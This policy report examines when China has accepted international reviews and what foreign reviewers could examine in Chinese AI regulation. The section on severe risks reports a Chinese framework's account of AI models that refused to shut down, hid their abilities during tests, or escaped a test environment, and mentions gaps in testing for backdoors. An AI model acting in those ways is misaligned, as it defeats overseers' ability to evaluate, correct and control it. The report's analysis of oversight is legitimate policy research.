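At the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009, the United States wanted other countries to be able to check whether China was keeping its climate promises. China had pledged to reduce the carbon dioxide it emitted for each unit of economic output. It regarded this as a voluntary measure that it was funding itself, and did not accept that foreigners had a right to verify it. Dialogue Earth reported that verification was a sticking point in the talks and that China and many other developing countries were wary of intrusive monitoring of their industry.

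Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, said the United States would help raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries only if all major economies accepted transparency. If China had refused outright, other developing countries could have blamed it for losing them the money.

Under the resulting Copenhagen Accord, developing countries would accept international verification of measures that had foreign support, according to Advocate (2010), a magazine of the University of Georgia's law school. They would verify self-funded measures themselves, report the results every two years and submit to "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that respected national sovereignty. Developed countries had to accept international verification of their emission cuts, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

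The Copenhagen Accord required international verification of developing countries' climate measures only when those measures received international support. This was a good result for China, which could pay for its own. *Implications of the Copenhagen Accord for Global Climate Governance* concluded that China and India had agreed to more reporting but to "virtually no" international monitoring or verification. That is a fair reading of the accord, a political document that left the details for later.

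Governments settled most of the details at Durban in 2011. A team of experts analyses each country's report in consultation with its government and publishes a summary. Other governments can then question the country at a workshop. The rules describe the process as non-intrusive and non-punitive, and they exclude discussion of whether a country's policies are appropriate. No one visits power stations to check their emissions. China had therefore turned a demand for verification into a mild form of peer review.

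China has taken part but has been slow to report. The first reports were due in December 2014, with some leeway for developing countries, and China submitted its first in January 2017. It submitted two more, in 2019 and at the end of 2023. A strict two-year schedule would have required five reports by then. The main emissions figures in each report were about four to five years old, so they were a poor guide to China's emissions at the time.

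The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced this procedure with a single system for rich and poor countries. Experts now review every country's report, with some flexibility for developing countries that need it. China submitted its first report under the new system at the end of 2024. It has gradually accepted closer examination than it did in 2009, but its conditions have lasted in the Paris Agreement, which requires the system to be non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of sovereignty for all countries.

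### What separates the cases

| | Reciprocity | Scope | China's control over access | Cost of refusing | Who might be blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Same rules for all members | Set by treaty | Low at declared plants | Breach of a treaty | Nobody, in a routine inspection |
| Nuclear safeguards | Similar arrangements for the other four nuclear-weapon states | Facilities China lists | High | Low | Nobody |
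| Audit firms | Mostly on paper | Auditors of companies listed in the US | Low over what inspectors see, higher over how | Up to 200 companies off US exchanges | Private firms |
| COVID-19 origins | None for the laboratory audits | Never negotiated | Never negotiated | Criticism | Possibly the Chinese state |
| Climate measures | Stricter checks for rich countries | National reports | High | Blame for a failed summit | Nobody |

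Control over access only partly explains which inspections China has accepted. China decides which nuclear facilities are on the list for inspection, but the OPCW chooses among declared chemical plants and the PCAOB chooses which audits to inspect. Reciprocity also matters to Beijing, which insisted on it in the audit agreement and wanted origin studies in other countries as well as China. But hardly any American companies list their shares in mainland China, so the audit agreement it accepted was one-sided in practice.

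The best-supported explanation for China's choices is what it stood to lose by refusing, because that is the one factor that changed during a dispute. The Americans wanted much the same access in 2022 as they had ten years earlier, but by then Chinese companies' listings were under threat. This doesn't explain everything, though, since China had little to lose by refusing nuclear safeguards and accepted them anyway. The safeguards required so little of China that the benefit to its reputation was probably enough.

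China most likely refused the WHO's COVID-19 laboratory audit because it feared blame. The PCAOB can fine an accounting firm without accusing the Chinese government of anything, whereas a laboratory audit might have made the state answerable for a pandemic that killed millions. China's consultations with the IMF also stopped when a new label could have led to a finding of currency manipulation. But China faced little penalty for refusing the WHO, so it is unclear whether it would still have refused under the kind of pressure that made it open its audit firms to inspectors. An OPCW challenge inspection would be a better test because it would involve both an accusation and a treaty duty to admit inspectors.

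How outsiders made each request also mattered. China helped negotiate the chemical weapons treaty over many years and knew before it joined what inspectors could look at. The audit agreement specified who chose the files and who could attend the interviews. The WHO put its plan to member states in a closed briefing without first agreeing with China what an audit would involve, which records it would cover or who would carry it out. China might have refused the WHO even if they had agreed on terms, but it would have had to object to something more specific than the motives behind the plan. Foreign governments that wanted to inspect Chinese AI laboratories would need to settle such terms with China first.

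## Why has China agreed to be reviewed?

China accepted each kind of review for different reasons. It went through FATF's first evaluation to become a member, and membership required the later ones. China is bound by treaty to hold IMF consultations, so its main choice was whether to publish the results. The IAEA reviews were voluntary, and China probably invited them mostly for the technical advice. In all three cases, China also seems to have wanted to look like a responsible power.

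China's leaders have not explained their reasoning in public. The evidence comes mostly from timing, official statements and scholars' interviews, so any ranking of these motives is uncertain.

### Joining a club

FATF first let China attend a Plenary as an observer in February 2005, after China committed to implement FATF's standards and be evaluated. China could become a member only after "a successful mutual evaluation" (FATF 2005).

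China changed its laws to join the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Moir described an anti-money laundering law as a prerequisite for membership in *China FATF bid to heat up war on dirty money*, and China passed its first such law in late 2006. On 11 June 2007 it issued detailed rules requiring banks to report suspicious transactions promptly. It was a member by the end of that month, according to China Daily's *China joins FATF anti-money laundering body* (2007).

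FATF set a low bar, admitting China even though it fell short on more than half of the Recommendations. FATF said that much work remained but gave China credit for proposing a detailed programme of improvements. FATF probably wanted China to join almost as much as China did, because a global standard would have had an obvious gap without one of the world's largest economies.

The main attraction for China was probably commercial. Central Banking's *Chinense membership of FATF* predicted that membership would help Chinese banks expand overseas. A foreign regulator deciding whether to license a Chinese bank has more reason to trust the bank if China meets international standards.

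China still has this motive. Zhou and Ouyang reported that the central bank made the next FATF evaluation a priority for 2026. Under its plan for 2026 to 2030, the bank also aims to expand the use of the renminbi abroad and open financial markets further in both directions, according to Xinhua's *China central bank reform plan targets high-level financial opening-up* (2026). A bad evaluation in 2027 would make both goals harder to reach.

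Membership does not explain the IAEA reviews, because countries can belong to the IAEA without ever inviting one.

### Writing the rules

Countries that join a review body can also help write its rules. China was a founding member of FATF's Eurasian partner body in October 2004, before it became a FATF observer. In April 2019 China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, told its anti-money laundering officials to put more staff and money into international work to "better support China's development strategy", according to its *PBC Holds 2019 Anti-Money Laundering Work Conference* (2019).

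On 1 July 2019, Xiangmin Liu, a senior official at China's central bank, began a one-year term as FATF's president. He had previously run the bank's anti-money laundering bureau and led China's delegation, according to FATF. Less than three months earlier, FATF had published its critical report on China.

*Credibility Gap* (2019), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, warned that presidents have "enormous power to set the FATF agenda". It argued that China might neglect problems that drew attention to its own failings, or use the presidency in its disputes over Hong Kong and Taiwan.

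Liu's programme (FATF, 2019) gave critics some reason for concern. It included a strategic review of how FATF evaluates countries and follows up the results, so an official from a country in enhanced follow-up would oversee the start of the review. But FATF's members had agreed to the review in February, before Liu took office, and he proposed opening the group that led it to every member. He also planned to publish best practices on identifying the owners of companies, a subject on which FATF had just given China a low rating.

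The strategic review led to the rules for the current round of evaluations. Those rules put more weight on effectiveness, where China had done badly, so if China had hoped to make evaluations easier, it did not succeed.

Influence over the rules better explains why China stays active in FATF than why it joined, because China had to wait 12 years for the presidency and could not have counted on getting it.

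### Penalties and reputation

China probably did not join FATF out of fear of penalties. When it became an observer, only Myanmar, Nauru and Nigeria were on FATF's public list of uncooperative countries, and FATF did not suggest in its announcement that China was at risk of being added.

China had more to fear by 2019, when it narrowly escaped referral for possible listing by FATF. Caixin Global's *China Needs to Do Better Collecting Data on Money Laundering, Agency Says* (2019) reported that overseas operations had damaged the reputation of China's state-owned financial institutions. In 2017 the US Treasury had named China's Bank of Dandong a primary money laundering concern for handling North Korean business, as FDD noted. Listing would have made foreign banks warier of all Chinese banks. This threat helps explain why China changed its laws after the evaluation, but by then it could not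 have refused evaluation without risking its membership.

The IMF and the IAEA have no comparable penalties. China may still have cared what other governments thought of it, which is the subject of Johnston, in *Social States*, a 2008 book about China's role in international security bodies from 1980 to 2000. Alastair Iain Johnston looked for cases in which China accepted limits on its own power although nobody had paid or threatened it to do so. He proposed three explanations:

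- mimicking, in which newcomers copy how other members behave
- social influence, in which officials seek status and try to avoid disapproval
- persuasion, in which officials change their minds

One of his cases was the nuclear test ban treaty. His evidence came largely from anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials between 1996 and 2001. Olson (2012) pointed out in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* that Chinese thinking may have changed since then.

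Later events fit social influence better than persuasion. China signed the test ban treaty in 1996 but still has not ratified it, so it gained some credit for supporting the treaty without becoming fully bound. The United States has not ratified it either, which also gives China a strategic reason to wait. *Pathways to socialisation* (2022) adds that influence runs both ways. It cites later work by Johnston showing that China and the United States each accept some parts of the international order and contest others, which makes it hard to tell who is influencing whom.

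The evidence for the reputation motive is better in banking. *An Unlikely Champion of Global Finance* examines why China adopted stricter rules than Basel III, the global standard for how banks protect themselves against losses, and did so ahead of schedule. Nobody would have punished China for simply meeting the standard. The study found that the main reason was that domestic groups shared an interest in improving China's international reputation, though factional politics and the low cost of adjusting also helped.

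Reputation probably works best as a motive when no powerful domestic group has much to lose. China did more than it had to where that was easy, but took until 2025 to extend its money laundering law to lawyers and estate agents.

### Findings to quote abroad

China also uses reviews to defend itself. In December 2025 Reuters called the IMF's endorsement "a valuable counter" during tensions with major trading partners, and reported that Beijing watched the IMF's consultation closely. That month the IMF raised its forecast for China's growth in 2025 from 4.8 to 5 percent and praised the economy's "notable resilience". In the same announcement, it told China to rely less on exports and cut unwarranted industrial support.

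The People's Bank of China, the central bank, does the same with FATF. Its *FATF Releases Second Follow-up AML/CFT Report on China* (October 2021) announced that FATF had raised China's ratings. At its April 2019 conference, the bank presented the FATF Plenary's adoption of the critical evaluation as a sign of significant progress, although adoption is a normal step in every FATF evaluation, whatever the ratings.

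But China cannot know that a review will help it. The president of the European Central Bank has cited the IMF's research against China's exchange-rate policy, and FATF gave China poor ratings in 2019. Favourable quotes are more likely to be a reason for inviting the IAEA, whose announcements usually praise the host. With the IMF and FATF, they are probably just a benefit of a process China had already accepted.

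### Expertise and support for reform

The IAEA reviews are the best evidence that China wanted to learn. In 2010 its nuclear regulator had too few people for the number of reactors China was building. China had no duty to invite the reviewers and faced no penalty for not inviting them. A good review might also have helped Chinese companies sell reactors abroad, but that would have been a weak reason to ask foreigners for dozens of recommendations.

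China probably also agreed to the FATF evaluations partly to learn from them. In 2019 an unnamed official at China's financial regulator told Caixin Global that the biggest challenge was whether a system built to international standards would work as expected. An outside evaluation of effectiveness could help answer that.

China got another outside opinion before its third FATF evaluation. In November 2025 the IMF published a note on China's money laundering controls as part of a wider assessment of its financial system. The note gave some conclusions from a new national risk assessment that China had not published, including that phone and internet fraud had become the biggest money laundering threat. It also suggested that China might not fully understand the risks from corruption and its own senior officials. China therefore had time to work on this before FATF's Plenary.

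Reviews can also help officials who already want reform, because an agency can tell reluctant ministries that China will be rated badly unless they cooperate. In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 18* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2012), the American political scientist Miles Kahler argued that Chinese elites had often "borrowed" international norms in this way to strengthen particular agencies or overcome opposition to economic reform.

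The central bank had a clear interest in the review because it needed other departments to fix many of the faults FATF found. In 2019 the People's Bank of China said that it had worked with them to tackle difficulties and had actively prepared for the evaluation. The ministries of public security and state security later joined it in issuing the sanctions rules of January 2026. Yang Haiping, a Chinese researcher quoted by Zhou and Ouyang, expected the rules to help these departments share data.

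This evidence is still indirect, because it shows that the central bank gained from the evaluations but not that its officials pushed for them with that aim. The seven years between FATF's report and the new rules suggest that a poor rating gave reformers only limited power over other ministries.

In her 2007 book *Beyond Compliance*, Ann Kent argued that taking part in international organisations had gradually changed China itself. According to Bath's review of the book, she chose China as a hard test because an authoritarian state seemed least likely to comply with international rules. Kent distinguished compliance, which means carrying out formal obligations, from cooperation with the purpose behind them. She found that China had often gone beyond compliance since taking its seat at the UN in 1971, with officials changing their attitudes and reforming domestic policy.

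Events since then have given Kent's argument mixed support. Consultations between China and the IMF, one of the organisations she studied, stopped in the year her book came out. Brookings (2020) noted that the national security law Beijing imposed on Hong Kong that year revived doubts about whether China keeps its commitments in good faith. But China's nuclear safety law and its revised money laundering law are good examples of the kind of domestic reform she described. In both cases, foreign reviewers had recommended changes that part of the Chinese government already wanted.

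### Does it help to be rated beside other powers?

Rosemary Foot and Andrew Walter gave more weight to fairness in *China, the United States, and Global Order* (2011). They compared how closely the two countries followed international norms on the use of force, economic policy, nuclear proliferation, climate change and financial regulation. According to Evans (2012), in *China and the Global Order*, China's behaviour had generally moved closer to the norms, while American behaviour showed no trend. The main exception for China was the IMF's oversight of economic policy.

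In a reply to critics published by Xia and colleagues, Foot and Walter named three things that shape a government's behaviour: how well a norm fits the country's dominant values, whether the government considers it fair, and how following it would affect the balance of power. The fit with dominant values matters most when an issue directly affects domestic politics.

This explains China's dispute with the IMF well. A stronger renminbi threatened exporters and jobs when China's leaders put growth and stability first. China also thought the IMF's 2007 decision was too lenient on rich countries, above all the United States. China had played little part in writing the rules, and the United States was unwilling to accept similar limits on its own economic policies.

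Foot and Walter also argued that enforcement was unlikely to be decisive for great powers. The 2022 audit agreement is a strong counterexample, because China gave way after American law put its companies' listings at risk. Their exception for the IMF has weakened too, now that China lets the IMF publish precise estimates of how undervalued the renminbi is.

Kahler expected China to follow international norms less consistently as it grew more powerful, especially when those norms threatened the regime's stability or its freedom to make policy. China's refusal to allow laboratory audits in Wuhan fits his prediction, but its continued acceptance of financial and nuclear reviews does not.

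If fairness matters this much, China should find a poor rating easier to accept when other major powers undergo the same review. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from large economies, recently provided a test of this. Its members have committed to periodic peer reviews, according to Finextra's *FSB recommends that Spanish financial sector further enhances its cyber resilience*.

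On 9 October 2026 the FSB published a review of how 19 jurisdictions would provide public money in a banking crisis. When a large bank fails, the authorities may need to lend it money while they restructure it or wind it up. Under the terms set out in the FSB's *Thematic peer review on public sector backstop funding mechanisms* (2026), reviewers examined whether this funding would be temporary and used only as a last resort, and whether the rules protected taxpayers and discouraged banks from taking risks in the hope of a rescue. The FSB says the review could recommend changes but not set new policy.

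Only the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Hong Kong fully met the standard, according to Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026).

| What the FSB assessed | Mainland China's rating |
|---|---|
| Overall | Materially non-compliant |
| Credibility of the funding | Materially non-compliant |
| Discouraging excessive risk-taking | Materially non-compliant |
| Recovering public losses | Largely compliant |

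Neither of China's two funds for dealing with failing banks had reached its target size. The central bank had not finished the practical arrangements for lending to one of them, the deposit insurance fund.

Caixin, a Chinese financial news outlet, reported all this two days after the review came out. It reported in its headline that several jurisdictions had received the "materially non-compliant" rating, which made the result look less like a Chinese failure, but it devoted its opening paragraph to the mainland's shortcomings.

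This coverage probably did not depend on the comparison. *China gets passing grade from international review of its anti-money laundering efforts* (2019), published by Caixin's English service, Caixin Global, had also reported the problems that FATF found when it evaluated China alone. Caixin is more willing to criticise than most Chinese media, so its reports are a poor guide to what officials think.

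Being reviewed alongside other powers probably makes it easier for Beijing to agree to a review, because it cannot easily claim to have been singled out. But there is little sign that it makes a bad result more welcome. Comparison can even make a poor rating more embarrassing. The FSB placed mainland China below the United States and Japan, two of its main rivals. China has also objected to how countries were compared, when its representative complained that the IMF's exchange-rate model treated very different countries alike.

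### How far does this record apply elsewhere?

The FATF, IMF and IAEA reviews may make China look more open than it is. China chose to join all three bodies, and it wanted market access in finance and foreign expertise in nuclear safety. It might be much less open to review in a field where it wanted neither.

Kahler similarly objected that Foot and Walter's book had skewed its results in China's favour by leaving out human rights. They replied that the omission did not significantly bias their conclusions, noting that China had signed the core human rights treaties and taken part in UN peace operations with human rights mandates. But signing a treaty is much easier than accepting criticism under it.

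China has accepted some review of its human rights record. In earlier work, Kent found that UN monitoring, particularly after 1989, had encouraged China to rely less on the principle of non-interference, according to a summary by Georgetown University's GIWPS. China has also gone through the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments question every member state about human rights. It has done so four times since 2009, using the sessions to defend its record and rejecting the main criticisms of its policy in Xinjiang. China can therefore accept a review in a sensitive field, but the review may do little to change its policy.

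China's past agreement to be reviewed may also be a weak guide to what it would accept now. It joined the IMF and the IAEA in the 1980s and FATF in 2007, when it was weaker and had more to gain from membership. Most of its later reviews took place under arrangements it already knew. The Paris Agreement's reporting system is one of the few new reviews it has joined since becoming a great power, and it is deliberately mild.

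### When China has taken part

China has usually accepted reviews when several of these conditions held, though none is clearly essential:

- It wanted something that depended on the review. FATF would not admit China as a member without an evaluation.
- Other major powers faced the same process. FATF, the IMF and the FSB all review the United States too.
- The review did not threaten a formal finding that China had broken its obligations. IMF consultations stopped over a label that could have led to one.
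- A Chinese agency stood to gain. The nuclear regulator wanted more technical capacity, and the central bank needed other departments to cooperate.
- The most sensitive matters stayed outside the review. The IAEA's missions did not cover military nuclear facilities.

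## What in Chinese AI oversight could foreign reviewers examine?

Foreign reviewers could examine China's many AI rules, the filings for its AI services and the officials in charge, much as the IAEA examined China's nuclear regulator. More than 1,200 AI services had gone through the filing system by the end of October 2026. Reviewers would learn less about severe risks, such as AI that helps build weapons or escapes human control, because China's binding rules mostly cover what AI services show the public, and its main guidance on severe risks is voluntary.

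### What the rules require

China has no general AI law. It relies on narrower rules, most of them from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, also lists three general laws that apply to AI, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, which select what people see online, took effect on 1 March 2022, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion must file them, and the CAC publishes a short description of how each one works. Rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media, which followed in January 2023, require providers to verify users' real identities.

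The main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for generative AI, date from August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and file its service before launch if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a condition that covers most public chatbots. The measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could apparently train a very capable model and use it internally for months without filing anything.

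Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a July 2026 regulation on AI companions from the CAC and four other agencies. According to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*, companion services with a million registered users need a further security assessment, and app stores must check that services comply before listing them.

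An amended Cybersecurity Law added AI to China's national law when it took effect on 1 January 2026. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the new provisions commit the government to stronger AI ethics rules and risk assessment, and to supporting innovation. These provisions give reviewers little to test because they mostly set goals for the state rather than duties for developers.

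China may later pass a general AI law. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said the country would speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation. She also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, Caixin reported. She gave no date in the remarks Caixin quoted. Several groups of legal scholars have published drafts, including one from Nanjing University for a short law that would leave the details to later regulations.

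A review in the next year or two would therefore examine a system that is about to change. That could make the advice more useful, as it did when the IAEA advised China before its nuclear safety law. But FATF gives credit only for laws in force, and reviewers who followed its method would have to mark China down for the missing law.

### How a chatbot gets through filing

DeepSeek, whose chatbot became famous worldwide in early 2025, was among the 346 services that had completed filing by the end of that March, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). Its filing documents are not public, but the general procedure is well known.

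A company applies through its provincial cyberspace office. It submits its user agreement, its instructions for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a report on its security assessment. It can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm.

The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard developed from a 2024 document by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The 2024 document listed 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of others' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. It also set numerical tests.

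| What the company checks | Threshold in the 2024 document |
|---|---|
| Training data, sampled by hand | At least 4,000 items, 96 percent of them acceptable |
| Blocked keywords | At least 10,000 |
| Test questions | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks |
| Answers to a sample of 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | Refuses at least 95 percent |
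| Questions the model should answer | Refuses no more than 5 percent |

The limit on needless refusals keeps a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything remotely sensitive.

Provincial officials review the file and test the model, then pass the case to the CAC in Beijing, which may test it again. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials tested companies' models with batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects. If the service passes, the CAC publishes its name, the company, the place and the date of filing. It does not publish the test results or the names of services that failed.

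An app that only calls a model someone else has filed goes through a simpler local registration. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice on filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), requires apps already online to display the name and number of the model they use.

| | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

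The earlier totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In September and October 2026, 133 services completed filing, or about three per working day. Reviewers could ask how many people handle these cases, how many applications fail, and how often the officials' test results differ from the company's. The CAC's notices don't include these figures, though the agency could probably provide them without revealing any company's secrets.

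Reviewers could also talk to companies that have been through the process, some of which are foreign. A headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple's AI service completed filing for its tablets and laptops in November. Meeting these companies privately, as FATF does with banks, would show whether the tests are as strict as the documents suggest.

The CAC also acts against services that skip filing. Chambers warns that the regulator can take them down in enforcement sweeps, especially if they have many users or produce illegal content. A review team could ask for a list of these cases and check a sample.

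### Where severe risks come in

China's fullest official account of severe risks is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and entered real computer systems. It calls for research towards agreed guidelines on catastrophic AI risks, and says AI must always remain under human control. An appendix covers managing the risks of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

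The CAC guided the drafting of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, and its technical centre took part, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Companies don't have to follow the framework, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said regulators could still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. That may be right, since Chinese companies have good reason to heed their regulator's recommendations. Reviewers could check by asking for cases in which an official used the framework to demand a change.

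Reviewers could reasonably start with testing, because the CAC has already admitted weaknesses there. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), one of the framework's drafters describes three layers of checks: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators do spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards.

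Several state-backed bodies are working on better tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists five categories in the 2026 version, including the security of coding models and AI smartphones. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities began building another benchmark in July 2026 to address concerns such as data leaks and false answers. Most of these tests cover ordinary product safety and security, though those of agents and coding models are also relevant to severe risks.

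Chinese AI companies publish little about their own safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, and only nine of those models had results published by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have tested many of the others privately. The regulator may not know whether they did, because the filing standard was written mainly for harmful content, and none of the 31 risks it lists is specifically about biological weapons or loss of control.

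### Who would answer the reviewers' questions?

The CAC is the obvious main counterpart because it runs the filing system and guides work on the safety framework, though it is a less natural one than the nuclear regulator was for the IAEA. The nuclear regulator deals only with nuclear safety, while the CAC also polices online speech and data. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission, and its website carries both names. A foreign team would therefore be asking a party body to open its files, and neither the nuclear regulator nor the central bank is a party body.

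Other departments hold much of the remaining evidence.

| Body | What it could explain |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Filings, security assessments, labelling, enforcement |
| Industry ministry | Policy towards developers; the work of CAICT |
| Market regulator | National and international AI standards |
| Planning agency | Plans for AI legislation and infrastructure |
| Police ministry | Crimes that involve AI |
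| Commerce ministry | Controls on exporting AI technology |

This need not prevent a review, because the central bank coordinated many departments for FATF's evaluations. But in AI, no department has a comparable record of collecting evidence from the others for a foreign review. Wang Zhiwei also said China needed better coordination where AI overlaps with data security and personal information. A general AI law could settle which department leads, or Beijing could name one just for the review.

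China's market regulator might be a useful counterpart for foreign reviewers. It has led work on 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are general and 49 are for uses such as smart cities. Peer review needs a shared standard, and Beijing would find it awkward to reject one it helped write. However, few of these standards are likely to deal with severe risks.

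### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Foreign experts looking for a Chinese partner will probably meet the China AI Safety and Development Association first. It is a network of research institutions that began work in February 2025, at the time of an AI summit in Paris. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and CAICT, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

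Several governments, including those of Britain and the United States, had already set up institutes to test advanced AI, and these institutes had formed an international network that at first left China out. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the association as apparently the Chinese government's response. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the experts more of the credit for creating it. Both accounts can be true, because leading academics could hardly have presented the association abroad as China's representative without official approval.

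The association has technical knowledge and foreign contacts. In July 2026 it held a closed meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including some from Britain, the United States, India and elsewhere. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, presented his team's work on automatic tests of advanced AI. He named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks, and argued that reproducible evaluations would build trust.

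But the association is not a regulator. It cannot approve a service, order a company to hand over test results or speak for the CAC about the CAC's decisions. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also describes obstacles to turning the association's expertise into influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on an earlier version of the framework, predicted that a new international organisation promoted by Beijing would take over the association's role abroad.

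The association could help choose experts, explain Chinese test methods and perhaps supply Chinese members for reviews of other countries. A review conducted only with the association might be useful as a discussion among scientists, but it would reveal little about how the state supervises companies.

### What could officials show?

The first column below lists material that anyone can already read. The other two columns are inferences from what China showed FATF and the IAEA and what it kept out of those reviews.

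| Already public | Could probably be shown in confidence | Probably closed |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, regulations and most standards | Staff numbers, budgets and training | Military AI |
| Lists of filed services and algorithms | Rejected applications and the reasons | AI used by the police and state security |
| The safety framework | Complete filings, with trade secrets removed | The party's internal instructions on content |
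| Descriptions of some test methods | Results of regulators' own tests | Models trained on highly sensitive state data |
| Some enforcement cases | Reports of serious incidents | Model weights and unpublished training methods |

The middle column would matter most to a review. A complete filing would show whether officials had questioned a company's figures or simply accepted them. Incident reports would show what went wrong after launch and how quickly the regulator responded. China recently clarified when network and infrastructure operators must report security incidents, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Some of these records should therefore exist, but they might not include AI failures that involved no security breach.

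The IAEA's missions are a precedent for confidential access, but they had decades of agreed nuclear safety standards to work from. The CAC might be more cautious about files that show how it controls speech.

Foreign reviewers would almost certainly not be allowed to examine military AI. The Cybersecurity Law leaves military networks to the Central Military Commission, and the Nuclear Safety Law treats military nuclear safety in much the same way. Excluding military AI would leave a serious gap in the review if the armed forces developed advanced models of their own. If they mostly adapted civilian models, reviewers could at least learn how China supervised those models before the armed forces received them.

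### Should a foreign team assess political censorship?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for everything from buggy code to political stability. The first group of risks in the filing standard includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and damage to the country's image. It also includes terrorism and obscenity, which most governments restrict in some form. HRIC (2026), a human rights organisation that monitors China, reports that Chinese models continue to reflect political and ideological restrictions.

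A foreign team would have good reason not to review the political part. In a review of effectiveness, a regulator would score higher the more reliably it made chatbots avoid discussing the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Democratic governments would be helping to improve censorship, and Chinese media, which quoted the IAEA's praise selectively, could present the result as a foreign endorsement. FATF had a similar problem with China's terrorist financing convictions.

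Human rights groups could object that silence about censorship would also help Beijing. A report that praised the filing system and ignored censorship would leave out much of the system's purpose. The review team could reduce this risk by saying at the start of its report that it had not assessed the political rules and did not endorse them.

The team couldn't completely separate oversight of political content from oversight of other risks, because the same company report covers political answers, discrimination and false medical advice, and the same officials read it. But reviewers could examine whether those officials verify what companies tell them, using only the non-political tests as examples. They could also ask how much staff time goes to each kind of risk. If nearly all of it went to political content, that would be an important finding about how China handles severe risks. The team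 could report it without judging the content rules.

Officials might prefer this arrangement too, since it would spare them from defending censorship to foreigners. There is some sign that the regulator takes other risks seriously. Its warnings about loss of control and the use of AI in biology were the headline of a September 2026 issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026).

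### Would the new export controls get in the way?

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The Ministry of Commerce's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministry did not appear to have issued a final list by early December. Until it does, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies.

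The draft has two levels. China would ban some exports outright, including software that uses AI to generate malicious code, and would require permission for others. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, a model would be restricted if it met any one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 calculations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training
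- it ranks among the world's ten most capable

Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt from the controls. According to 荣, the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt despite their size, but Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 is not. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not accessing them over the internet. Foreign reviewers could therefore still download the open models and query the closed ones.

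A review of the regulator should mostly fall outside the controls. Companies have to register when they sell technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign ownership, and showing a foreign expert a rejected application involves none of these. But the ministry can add other cases by notice, and China's general rules on technology exports also cover transfers through "economic and technical cooperation", which a cautious official could read broadly enough to include a review.

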